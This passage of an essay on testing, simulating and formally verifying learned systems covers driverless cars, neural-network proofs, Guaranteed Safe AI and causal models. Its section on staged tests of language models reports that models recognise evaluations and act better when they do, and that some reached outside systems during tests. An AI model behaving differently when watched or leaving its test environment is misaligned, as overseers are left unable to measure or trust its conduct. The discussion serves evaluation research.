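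Domain randomisation varies the uncertain numbers. The engineers might run every scenario with decelerations from 3 to 9 metres per second squared, and with many kinds of lighting and sensor noise, hoping that real conditions fall within these ranges. They can use it for both training and testing. Like any generous environment model, it helps only with variables that someone has listed. Wide ranges can also make a car too cautious. A car that always allowed for a deceleration of 3 would leave about 159 metres to stop at 30 metres a second, and other drivers would keep moving into the space.

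Engineers can also stage a sample of the simulated scenarios on a track, with dummies and hired drivers, and check whether the outcomes match. If they match in all of 100 randomly chosen scenarios, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the simulator is wrong in fewer than about 3 per cent of such scenarios. This is good evidence against gross errors in the physics or the sensor model, but weak evidence about rare crashes, because the simulated car in the earlier example crashed in only 0.2 per cent of the encounters. To show with the same confidence that the simulator's error rate is below a tenth of that figure, the engineers would need about 15,000 track tests without a mismatch.

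In replay, engineers feed the recorded sensor data from a real drive into the new software and compare its decisions with what happened, so they don't have to model the sensors or invent the scene. However, the recorded traffic cannot react if the new software drives differently from the recorded car. Suppose the recorded car and a vehicle 7 metres behind it both travel at a steady 15 metres a second. If the new software brakes at 4 metres per second squared for two seconds, its car covers 22 metres instead of 30. The vehicle behind still covers its recorded 30 metres, so the replay shows a collision, although a real driver would probably have braked.

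A learned simulator is meant to solve this problem. Engineers train a network on recorded drives to predict how other drivers would have responded if the car had acted differently, and to generate what its sensors would have received. The results can look very realistic, but the network has learned from the same kind of sample as any other classifier or generator. If the recordings contain many patrol cars and no traffic breaks, the simulated officers may let the car past. Testing the simulator on recordings held back from training will not expose this error, since those recordings have no traffic breaks either. If the driving software learned from the same drives, it will tend to have the same omissions as the simulator.

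### Recordings and Smith's diagram

Smith claimed that simulation tests only the link between program and model, and Thompson claimed that it repeats the specification's omissions. Both claims are right about a simulator that people build entirely from their own descriptions, but too strong for replay, because recorded sensor data contain things that nobody listed. If someone had recorded the Thule radar at moonrise and played the recording into a new version of the warning program, the alarm would have rung, even if nobody had worked out what the echo was. Track tests also test the link between model and world directly, by comparing the simulator's predictions with measurements.

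These methods only partly answer Smith's objection. A replay is faithful until the software departs from the recorded drive, and after that the consequences have to come from a model. Track tests cover the situations that someone decided to stage. His objection still applies to anything outside both, even if the simulator is learned.

### Limiting the claim

A company can also make a smaller claim by limiting a driving system's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work, such as particular streets, low speeds and weather without snow. In the notation of Jackson and Zave, the domain belongs to W, the assumptions about the world. It is an unusual assumption because the company can help make it true by not running its cars in other conditions, whereas the engineers at Thule could not keep the moon out of the beam.

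On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a 40-mile-an-hour road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes to narrow the approved conditions, excluding times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads while it worked on a permanent remedy. The response was quick and sensible, but a weather forecast is only a rough guide to whether a particular lane is under water. In May Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

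The boundary of the domain is most useful when the car can reliably tell which side it is on. A rule against driving on freeways is easy to enforce because a map shows which roads are freeways. A rule against driving on freeways with construction is harder to enforce because the car has to recognise construction, which it may do badly.

The standard ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even when no part is broken, as at Thule. It sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them. If a scenario is known to be unsafe, the engineers can redesign the system to handle it or exclude it from the domain. Unknown unsafe scenarios are harder to deal with, and the standard has engineers search for them, by analysis and by driving, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A scenario may be known to others but not to the people doing the analysis, as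 the moon's echo was at Thule.

A method that goes back to Turing gives a rough estimate of how often new kinds of scenario will turn up, although nobody can count the ones still unknown. If a company's cars met 20 kinds of dangerous situation exactly once each in 10 million miles, the chance of meeting a new kind in the next mile would be about two in a million. The estimate would no longer apply after the company opened its service to freeways.

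### Driverless taxis on the road

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five American cities or regions by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. But those miles included at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* cites a federal record of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. The record doesn't suggest the Waymo was to blame, but the human death rate in the calculation counts deaths regardless of fault.

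The evidence about injuries is much stronger. Waymo estimates that its cars had 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. These are the company's own figures, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That study covered about 50 million miles.

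Critics mostly dispute what the comparison shows. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic emergency braking. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that totals can hide unusual cases. The institute's president, David Harkey, considers the current data collection system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. In an earlier edition of its figures, Waymo also specified that its human benchmark covered surface streets, not freeways.

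Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director at the company, mentioned that construction and police activity can be different on freeways.

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. Waymo stopped its freeway service and recalled all 3,871 affected cars for a software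 update. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June.

The fix did not last. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and the next day another tried to get past patrol cars running a traffic break in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The June update had also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. That limit may be why the update didn't help with the traffic break, although no published finding confirms this.

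California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo's cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that rules adopted on 28 April had given the department the power to restrict part of a company's service and had allowed police to cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. The ban has no end date, and Waymo has to show that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, and on 19 November it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy.

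As with the birds on the DEW Line, the engineers had thought of roadworks, but whatever tests the June software passed did not represent roadworks well enough. The school-bus remedy may be another example. Waymo described its validation as successful, but NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

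Crash statistics would have given little warning that cars were entering construction zones, because a car can drive through an active work site many times without hitting anyone. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes, which it defines as any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. *Data* found no crash in these records connected with freeway construction in Phoenix, where six of the entries into construction zones had occurred.

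Still, people usually survive when the companies' taxis fail, and engineers can then change the software. Launch-on-warning could never be corrected this way. Thompson's cycle of use, failure and modification is working for the taxis, though slowly and at some risk to road workers.

### Staged tests of language models

Before developers let a language model act on people's behalf, they give it tasks in a staged environment, such as an invented company with emails and files, and check whether it deceives anyone or exceeds its instructions. The environment has the same parts as a driving simulator. Someone writes the scenario, a program responds to the model's commands, and another language model may play the other people.

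A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated. The models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test.

The score could greatly understate how often a model breaks its instructions in real tasks. Suppose a model breaks them in 10 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real and 1 per cent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real tasks for tests, it will break its instructions in 2.8 per cent of tests but about 9.6 per cent of real tasks.

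Measured rate: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

Rate in use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 9.6%

Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 2.8 per cent more precisely.

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it, as regulators revealed in 2015. Engineers wrote that rule on purpose, but a language model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. It could use any consistent difference between tests and real use to recognise a test, much as the chest X-ray networks used differences between hospitals.

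Checking a model's written reasoning for remarks about testing is useful, but the model might respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Developers can also make the tests more realistic by starting from real conversations, but this has the same limit as other forms of replay. The person in the recorded conversation can't react when the new model gives a different answer.

In 2026 developers disclosed that they had run evaluations in environments they wrongly believed were cut off from the internet, and that models had reached real computer systems outside the test. This was a different kind of fault, because the false assumption was about the test environment itself, which the developers had set up and could have inspected. NORAD had a similar failure in 1979, when a simulated attack appeared on its live screens.

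Engineers can check that a test environment is isolated more easily than they can list everything in the sky. Before the test, they can try to connect to an outside computer from inside the environment, and during the test they can monitor outgoing traffic. These checks matter more if models have learned to expect tests, because a model that reaches a real company's computer may mistake it for part of the test.

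## Proofs about learned systems

Researchers can now prove some facts about neural networks as well as test them, even though nobody wrote the rules the networks follow. A trained network is a fixed formula, so researchers can reason about it as they would about any other program.

Proofs about learned systems also need a specification, and nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a bird. Most proofs about image classifiers therefore concern a narrower property called local robustness, which means that the classifier gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of a given picture.

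### A proof about two neurons

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, with brightness x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3. A network with two neurons computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 3

and labels the picture "bird" if the score is positive. Here the score is 8 − 2 − 3 = 3. The aim is to prove that the label stays the same if each pixel changes by at most 1.

Bound propagation carries the lowest and highest possible values from the pixels through the network to the score.

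| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 6 |
| x₂ | 2 | 4 |
| h₁ | 6 | 10 |
| h₂ | 0 | 4 |
| Score | 6 − 4 − 3 = −1 | 10 − 0 − 3 = 7 |

The lower bound on the score is negative, so this calculation doesn't prove robustness. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires the first pixel to be 4, with the highest h₂, which requires the same pixel to be 6. The pixel can't be both. A better method uses formulas for the neurons' values instead of numerical bounds. Neither neuron's sum can be negative in this range, so the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 3, or 2x₂ − 3. The second pixel is at least 2, so the score is at least 1, and the network labels every picture in the range "bird".

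If the pixels can change by 1.2, the sum in the second neuron may be negative, and the verifier has to consider two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the score is still 2x₂ − 3, which is at least 0.6. If x₁ is smaller, h₂ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 3, which is at least 2.6. The label therefore stays the same in both cases. No proof is possible for changes of up to 1.6, because pixels of 5 and 1.4 give a score of −0.2.

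A network with 300 neurons could require 2^300 cases, but verifiers avoid most of them. A verifier can often use bounds to determine whether a neuron's sum is positive. For other neurons, it can replace the bend at zero with straight lines above and below it. It splits a neuron into two cases only when the resulting bound is too loose.

### Outside the stated distance

A robustness proof does not show that the label is right. A network that labelled everything "bird" would be perfectly robust. If a network mistakes a gull for a landbird, a verifier may prove that it makes the same mistake on every nearby picture.

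The proof also does not cover pictures beyond the stated distance, and that distance may have little to do with how real pictures vary. It is usually a limit on how much each pixel can change, which makes the calculation easy. But if a camera moves slightly, pixels along the edge of a dark bird against a bright sky can change from black to white, the largest change possible, although a person would hardly notice. This limit also allows patterns of speckle that no camera is likely to produce.

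Researchers can replace the distance with a generative model that adds fog to images, for example, and prove that the label stays the same for every image the model can generate. This guarantee is closer to what engineers want, but it depends on whether the model can generate the kind of fog that will appear in the camera's images.

Each proof covers one picture and the pictures close to it. When a verifier succeeds on 9,000 of 10,000 test pictures, engineers can expect it to succeed on about 90 per cent of later ones only if all the pictures are drawn independently from the same distribution (the i.i.d. assumption).

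### Aircraft and the scale of the tools

Engineers can write more useful specifications when a network's inputs are a few measured quantities, as in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best manoeuvre for a vast number of encounters and stored the results in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for the aircraft's computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table. Each takes the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft, and outputs one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict".

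In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to check requirements for these networks. One requirement was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved some of the requirements and found inputs for which the networks violated others. These results are more informative than a proof about speckle, because aviation experts can explain why each requirement matters.

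However, these proofs cover only the advice the system gives. To prove that there will be no collision, engineers would also need a model of the sensors and of both aircraft, as with McCarthy's landing program.

ACAS Xu is now a standard benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered the latest contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight. A tool earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer and scored zero if it reached no conclusion. Answering therefore raised a tool's expected score only if the answer was more than 93.75 per cent likely to be right. Each benchmark had a total time limit of six hours, which would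 allow an average of 3.6 minutes per question for 100 questions.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds like those in the two-neuron example with repeated splitting. The benchmarks included small ACAS Xu networks, each with about 13,000 weights, and VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million. Size alone doesn't reliably predict difficulty, because a verifier may settle a question about a large network if the permitted changes are tiny.

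Language models are much larger. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argued that even a model with a few billion weights is far beyond what verifiers can usefully handle. He maintains a widely used library for testing programs and is not opposed to formal verification in general. Faster verifiers would help, but they would not define what counts as a harmful answer.

### When the arithmetic differs

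Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers store most numbers with limited precision. A common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. In this format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so a network that then subtracts 16,777,216 gets 0 instead of 1. If the network's label depends on whether the result exceeds 0.5, the computer will output a different label from the one the verifier proved.

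Researchers have constructed networks and pictures for which a verifier "proves" robustness, but the label changes when the network runs on a real computer. The result also depends on the order of operations, which may differ between chips and software libraries. In the example, a computer that subtracted before adding would get the right answer.

The competition faced a milder version of this problem. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke a property's constraints by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed one. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output satisfies it only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer can't be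 used to penalise another tool's proof.

Rounding errors are usually small, and a verifier can account for them by widening its bounds to cover every order of operations that the hardware might use. Hatfield-Dodds therefore overstates the problem in calling conclusions about real numbers "completely irrelevant" to actual models. Ignoring rounding is a mistake about the computer rather than its surroundings, like the CompCert error over a 16-bit number.

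### From outputs to outcomes

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Wing, propose to prove what effects an AI system's output will have on the world. Their approach needs a world model that describes the effects of each action, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the model. In Jackson and Zave's scheme, the world model is W and the safety specification is R.

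Suppose a neural network controls the heater of a water tank, and the temperature must stay below 50 degrees. In the world model, the heater raises the temperature by at most 0.6 degrees a second, and the temperature doesn't rise when the heater is off. The network makes a decision every five seconds. Engineers add a gatekeeper, a small program that turns the heater off if the temperature is 47 degrees or more when the network makes a decision.

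If the temperature is below 47, it can rise by at most 3 degrees before the next decision, so it stays below 50. If it is between 47 and 50, the heater is off and the temperature doesn't rise. A tank that starts below 50 therefore stays below 50, whatever the network outputs. The proof requires no analysis of the network's weights, so it avoids the problem of size.

The model can still be wrong, since sunlight might warm the tank while the heater is off. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to allow for such errors. One is to include the probability that the model is wrong. If this is at most ε at each step, a proved property holds for n steps with a probability of at least

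(1 − ε)ⁿ

For the tank, an ε of one in a million gives a guarantee of about 98 per cent for a day but only 0.2 per cent for a year. A guarantee of 99 per cent for a year requires an ε of about one in 630 million. To support this figure with 95 per cent confidence by observation alone, engineers would need to run one tank for about 300 years, or 300 similar tanks for a year, without an error.

When engineers have no reliable probabilities, they can use a conservative model that allows a set of behaviours, and have the verifier check every one. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that such a model must be accurate but need not be exact. The limit of 0.6 degrees a second is accurate even if the heater usually warms the water by only 0.4.

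A model that is too conservative may rule out useful behaviour. Suppose a car's model allows for anyone at the kerb stepping out at any moment. With the braking figures from the earlier track test, a car two metres from such a person could go no faster than about 8 miles an hour. If the model excludes sudden steps, the car can go faster, but someone has to justify the exclusion.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it is in use. If the tank warms by 4 degrees in five seconds, the model must be wrong, and a backup system can cut the power and let in cold water. For a driverless car, the backup would have a simpler specification and rely on weaker assumptions about the road. But a monitor can detect an error only if the error affects something it measures, so one that checked only apparent distances would have missed the moon at Thule.

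In a comment on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. Even with a guarantee, it makes sense to keep checking the world model, because the guarantee depends on it.

### Hazards without an adequate model

Critics object that no adequate world model exists for the hazards that matter most. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a system that checks DNA sequences before a machine makes them. Its world model would relate molecular structures to disease, so that the verifier could keep the risk of harm below a set limit. Hatfield-Dodds described a similar proposal as requiring a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

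The state of biological modelling supports this objection. In 2022, a team simulated 20 minutes in the life of one bacterial cell with a deliberately minimal set of genes. To predict what a new virus would do to a person, researchers would have to model many kinds of human cell over weeks or years, and they would need data about that person's body. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A chatbot's effects may be even harder to model, because its answer can reach anyone, and what each reader does with it depends on their beliefs and circumstances.

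The proponents' best replies avoid the need for a complete simulation. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, wrote in a comment on Ammann's article that the DNA machine could use a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board. A gatekeeper would only have to check whether a sequence was on the list. This is feasible, and like other lists of permitted actions, it fails by blocking harmless requests. But the proof would show only that a sequence was approved, not that it was harmless. The board would still have to consider whether someone could join several approved sequences into a dangerous one, and scientists would need approval for every new sequence.

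Agustín Martínez Suñé, who later became ARIA's science and technology lead for this work, objected that critics had exaggerated the aim. The approach does not require a zero failure rate, because the specification can limit the probability of harm. This answers the complaint that certainty is impossible, but engineers still need a model good enough to calculate that probability.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because any AI system able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. This does not follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every harmful plan the system might choose. The system's knowledge might also be stored in billions of weights, where nobody could inspect it.

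They add that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, as the turnstile example showed. Whether a proof is also worth the effort depends on how much of the risk comes from errors in reasoning rather than from the assumptions. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that for AI the time would be better spent directly on what might go wrong.

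### ARIA's programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the main public test of these ideas. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams across the UK were to develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA intended these teams to work on physical and operational systems, such as energy grids and supply chains.

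In November 2025, ARIA stopped a competition to develop specialised AI for the work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected commercial models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million for that part of the programme to tools that help AI agents write models and proofs.

ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of applications to physical systems, although existing projects continued. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million in total, for work such as containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser.

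In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for these changes: AI had advanced faster than expected, and countries had become less likely to agree that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. ARIA did not attribute the changes to a failure of world models, but they move the programme towards software, where engineers can describe the environment most completely.

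The demonstrations so far are modest. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes, but it is still working with companies to build and test a system. As a first demonstration of the tools, Dalrymple proposed a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

Ammann's main precedent is HACMS, an older programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that put proved software on real vehicles, including a helicopter that could carry a crew. The software, which included a proved operating system core called seL4, held up when testers repeatedly tried to break in. This is good evidence that proof can make software more secure, but not evidence about how the helicopter would behave in bad weather.

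In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described a smaller demonstration, in which a program examined a network trained to add numbers and rewrote the network's method as ordinary code. A verifier then proved, without reasoning about the network's weights, that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Tegmark called it a toy example. Addition, like factoring, is a purely mathematical task.

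### Where the physics is known

The approach is strongest for engineered systems with well-measured physics, such as electrical equipment, aircraft controls and railway signals. Engineers choose the parts, test them against their descriptions and can often keep conditions within the range the proof assumes. For the water tank, they can measure how fast the heater warms the water, shade the tank from the sun and replace the heater if it no longer matches the model. The thermometer also measures the quantity that the specification limits.

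Even there, the model can omit something an attacker can use. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. For example, rapidly reading one row of a memory chip can change bits in the next row, and a proof about the software alone would not cover this. Once engineers know about the effect, they can measure it and include it in the model, but they have no comparable way to measure how a stranger will respond to a persuasive message.

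## Whether learning from data escapes the 1985 argument

Smith and Thompson wrote about programs whose designers had to describe the world before anyone could write the code. A learned program gets its rule from recordings instead. Some people would count a recording as a piece of the world and others as another description of it, with good arguments for both views.

### Data as contact with the world

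Suppose the engineers at Thule had recorded the radar for a year and drawn 10,000 tracks from the recordings at random. If one track in every 1,000 came from a kind of echo nobody had thought of, the sample would still almost certainly include it, since the chance of missing it would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The engineers could also label the moon's echoes without recognising them, because if nobody had attacked North America that year, they could label every track harmless.

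A test on such recordings, like the replay of a recorded drive, compares the program with the world, at least for the place and year they cover. An alarm that rang at moonrise would fail this test. Thompson's claim that designers must describe all the relevant circumstances in advance is therefore too strong here, because designers can record circumstances they could not have described.

Smith's statement that there was no theory of the link between model and world also needs qualifying. Hoeffding's inequality, published 22 years earlier, relates a program's error rate on a sample to its error rate on whatever produced the sample. Statisticians can now also measure and correct for some shifts. But these methods start from inputs and labels that somebody has chosen. Statisticians can use the inequality to estimate how often the alarm's answers will differ from the labels, but not to check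 whether the radar measured the right things.

### What people choose before they record

People choose the sensor first, and at Thule this choice mattered most, because no number of recordings would have helped an alarm that received only the apparent distance. People also choose the categories and labels. For example, someone has to decide how to label a rocket carrying a satellite, which is not an attack but may look like one. People also decide where and when to record and which recordings to keep, and a technician who deleted strange tracks as equipment faults might discard recordings of the moon.

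Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, examine such choices in tests that computer scientists treat as measures of general ability. They compare these tests to a museum that Grover visits in a Sesame Street book, which is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, but the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

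One of the examples Raji and colleagues give is ImageNet, which one of its creators described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. The creators took its classes from WordNet, a hierarchy of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose. About 45 per cent of the photographs came from the United States and about 1 per cent from China. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures of weddings and spices.

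Another example is GLUE, a collection of tests of language understanding. Its creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and rejected some for licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. They did not derive the tasks from a theory of what language understanding requires, and all the tasks were in English. Microsoft nevertheless said in January 2021 that a model's success on the harder version, SuperGLUE, marked "an important milestone toward general AI".

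Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can measure general ability, and that expanding the dataset will not help. Its finite size is only part of the problem, since a poll of 1,000 voters can represent millions. A pollster can choose names at random from an electoral roll, but there is no such list of all objects or all uses of language. Sampling "everything" at random requires deciding what everything includes, and that decision is an environment model.

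This is a strong objection to calling a test general, but a weaker objection to using one. A classifier's ImageNet score predicted its accuracy on the rebuilt test very well, even though the classes were arbitrary. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for specific tasks. For broader questions, they recommend methods such as audits and sets of test cases that vary one circumstance at a time. These would find faults that don't show up in an average score, but someone still has to choose which circumstances to vary.

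### Smith's view in 2019

Smith returned to these questions in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where he credited machine learning with a real advance over the symbolic programs of the 1970s and 1980s. The London Review of Books article *insanely complicated hopelessly inadequate* describes his comparison of a map of some islands with a photograph of them. The map shows each island clearly, but in the photograph it is hard to tell where an island ends or even how many there are. Designers of symbolic programs supplied the map and assumed the world was already divided that way. Neural networks start with something more like the photograph and find weak patterns among thousands of pixels.

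Smith thought learning from data worked better because the world is more detailed than any set of neat categories. The MIT Alumni Association's *The Implications of Second-Wave AI and Deep Learning* reports his belief that we can learn about the nature of the world from the success of these systems. Learning from data partly answers his 1985 complaint, because the designers no longer have to choose every concept the program will use.

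The advantage can disappear when the network gives its answer. According to Hauser's review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith thought that reducing a network's complex calculation to an image label or a credit score repeated the main failure of symbolic AI. The software in the Uber car in Tempe, for example, predicted a woman's path from a single word such as "vehicle" or "other". Smith also doubted that systems could usefully explain themselves, because an explanation in words requires the same simplification.

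Smith called what computers do "reckoning", and applied the term to both symbolic programs and neural networks. He thought they lacked "judgment", which includes knowing that a representation can be wrong and that the world should take precedence when the two differ. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes his example of a computer that has to copy a file to a USB stick. If a trickster swaps the stick just before copying starts, the computer will use the wrong one, because it can't distinguish a particular stick from whatever is in the slot.

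An engineer could make the computer check the stick's serial number. This would stop most tricksters, but the computer would still accept a forged stick with the same number. The captain at Thule did something more useful when he treated the alarm as a report that might be wrong and turned off the transmitter to test it.

Smith's idea of judgment also required a system to care whether it was right, and he wrote of computers that "Nothing matters to them". It is less clear why a reliable alarm would need to care. A monitor that cuts the power when a water tank heats faster than is possible under its model gives the world precedence over that model without caring about the tank. Keer, who admired the book, had trouble telling which parts of judgment were meant as a specific mechanism and which as a broader vision.

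Hauser reports that Smith wanted people always to contribute their judgment when they use these systems. Smith's 1985 paper gave people a smaller role and warned that they also reason from partial models. Hauser objects that people often lack judgment too, and that some systems help create the facts they are supposed to measure. A low credit score, for example, changes what a person can afford to do.

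In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell connects the book with the museum story. She argues that however much data a system trains on, there will always be a door labelled "everything else", and AI can't yet deal reliably with what is behind it. She links Smith's philosophy to the limits of training data, but she discusses his later books and does not mention his 1985 paper or use the term distribution shift. Wing more exactly compares the environment assumed in a proof with the distribution assumed in learning, but she bases the comparison on the logic of verification, not the moon example.

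Mitchell also says that AI does not have a world model. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is evidence against a broad version of this claim, although those games had fixed rules. Two theorems from Google DeepMind imply that a sufficiently capable system must have a world model, though in a narrower sense than Mitchell's.

### Why adapting to change requires a causal model

The theorems assume that one unchanging distribution produces all the data. Engineers can test this assumption on past data, for example by training an alarm on tracks from January to June and testing it on tracks from July to December. A steady error rate would show that little of importance changed between the two periods, but next year could still be different. An astronomer, by contrast, can calculate when the moon will rise next year without assuming that next year's radar tracks will resemble this year's,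 because the calculation is based on what causes the moon to move.

A causal model describes which things influence which others, and how strongly, so people can use it to predict the effects of a change. Records alone are often not enough to build one. Suppose 40 of 50 patients with a fever have an infection, and so do 10 of 50 patients without a fever. The next 100 patients have all taken a drug that prevents fever. About 50 of them will be infected if infections cause fever, but only about 20 if fever causes infections. The original figures are consistent with both, so even a program that had learned them perfectly could not determine which prediction is right.

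Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a program that makes good decisions after a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. They measure a decision's quality by its regret, which is how much worse its average result is than the best possible decision's. The proof shows how an observer could work out the model from the program's choices.

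Suppose a program chooses between a main radar and a backup. The main radar is worth 1 when it works and 0 when something disturbs it, while the backup is always worth 0.6. The observer wants to find q, the probability that an aurora disturbs the main radar. The program is told that there will be an aurora with probability r, and that otherwise nothing will disturb the radar. The average value of the main radar is then

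1 − rq

The observer increases r until the program switches to the backup. If the program always makes the best choice, it switches when 1 − rq equals 0.6, so a switch at r = 0.5 means q is 0.8. The observer can find out whether auroras affect the radar by doing the same for nights when something prevents an aurora.

If the program's choices may be up to 0.02 worse than the best, the same switch shows only that q is between 0.76 and 0.84. The model becomes exact as the regret falls to zero. Richens and Everitt extend this method to every variable that affects the result, including variables the program cannot observe. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes.

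The theorem has several conditions:

- The program must cope with every change that comes from altering the variables one by one, and with random mixtures of these changes.
- Each variable has a finite number of possible values, and the best decision must depend on how likely those values are.
- The program's decision must not affect the variables that determine its result, so the theorem covers a classifier but not a car that influences other drivers.
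- The result holds for almost all environments, with exceptions where the probabilities happen to cancel out.

The proof assumes that the program is told what has changed. This doesn't weaken the conclusion, because coping with unknown changes is at least as hard.

The theorem does not cover changes that add a new variable. If the engineers' variables were missiles, aircraft and auroras, a program could handle every mixture of them perfectly without representing the moon. Richens and Everitt could reply that the proof concerns the true set of variables, whether or not anyone has listed them, and that this set always included the moon. Under that interpretation, a program that copes with every change must represent the moon. But engineers could not confirm that a program copes with every change by testing it only on the changes they had thought of.

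The theorem therefore establishes what a robust program must know, but not how to obtain such a program. Richens and Everitt point out that training can't produce the model if the training data fit several causal explanations, as the fever records do.

### New goals in an unchanged world

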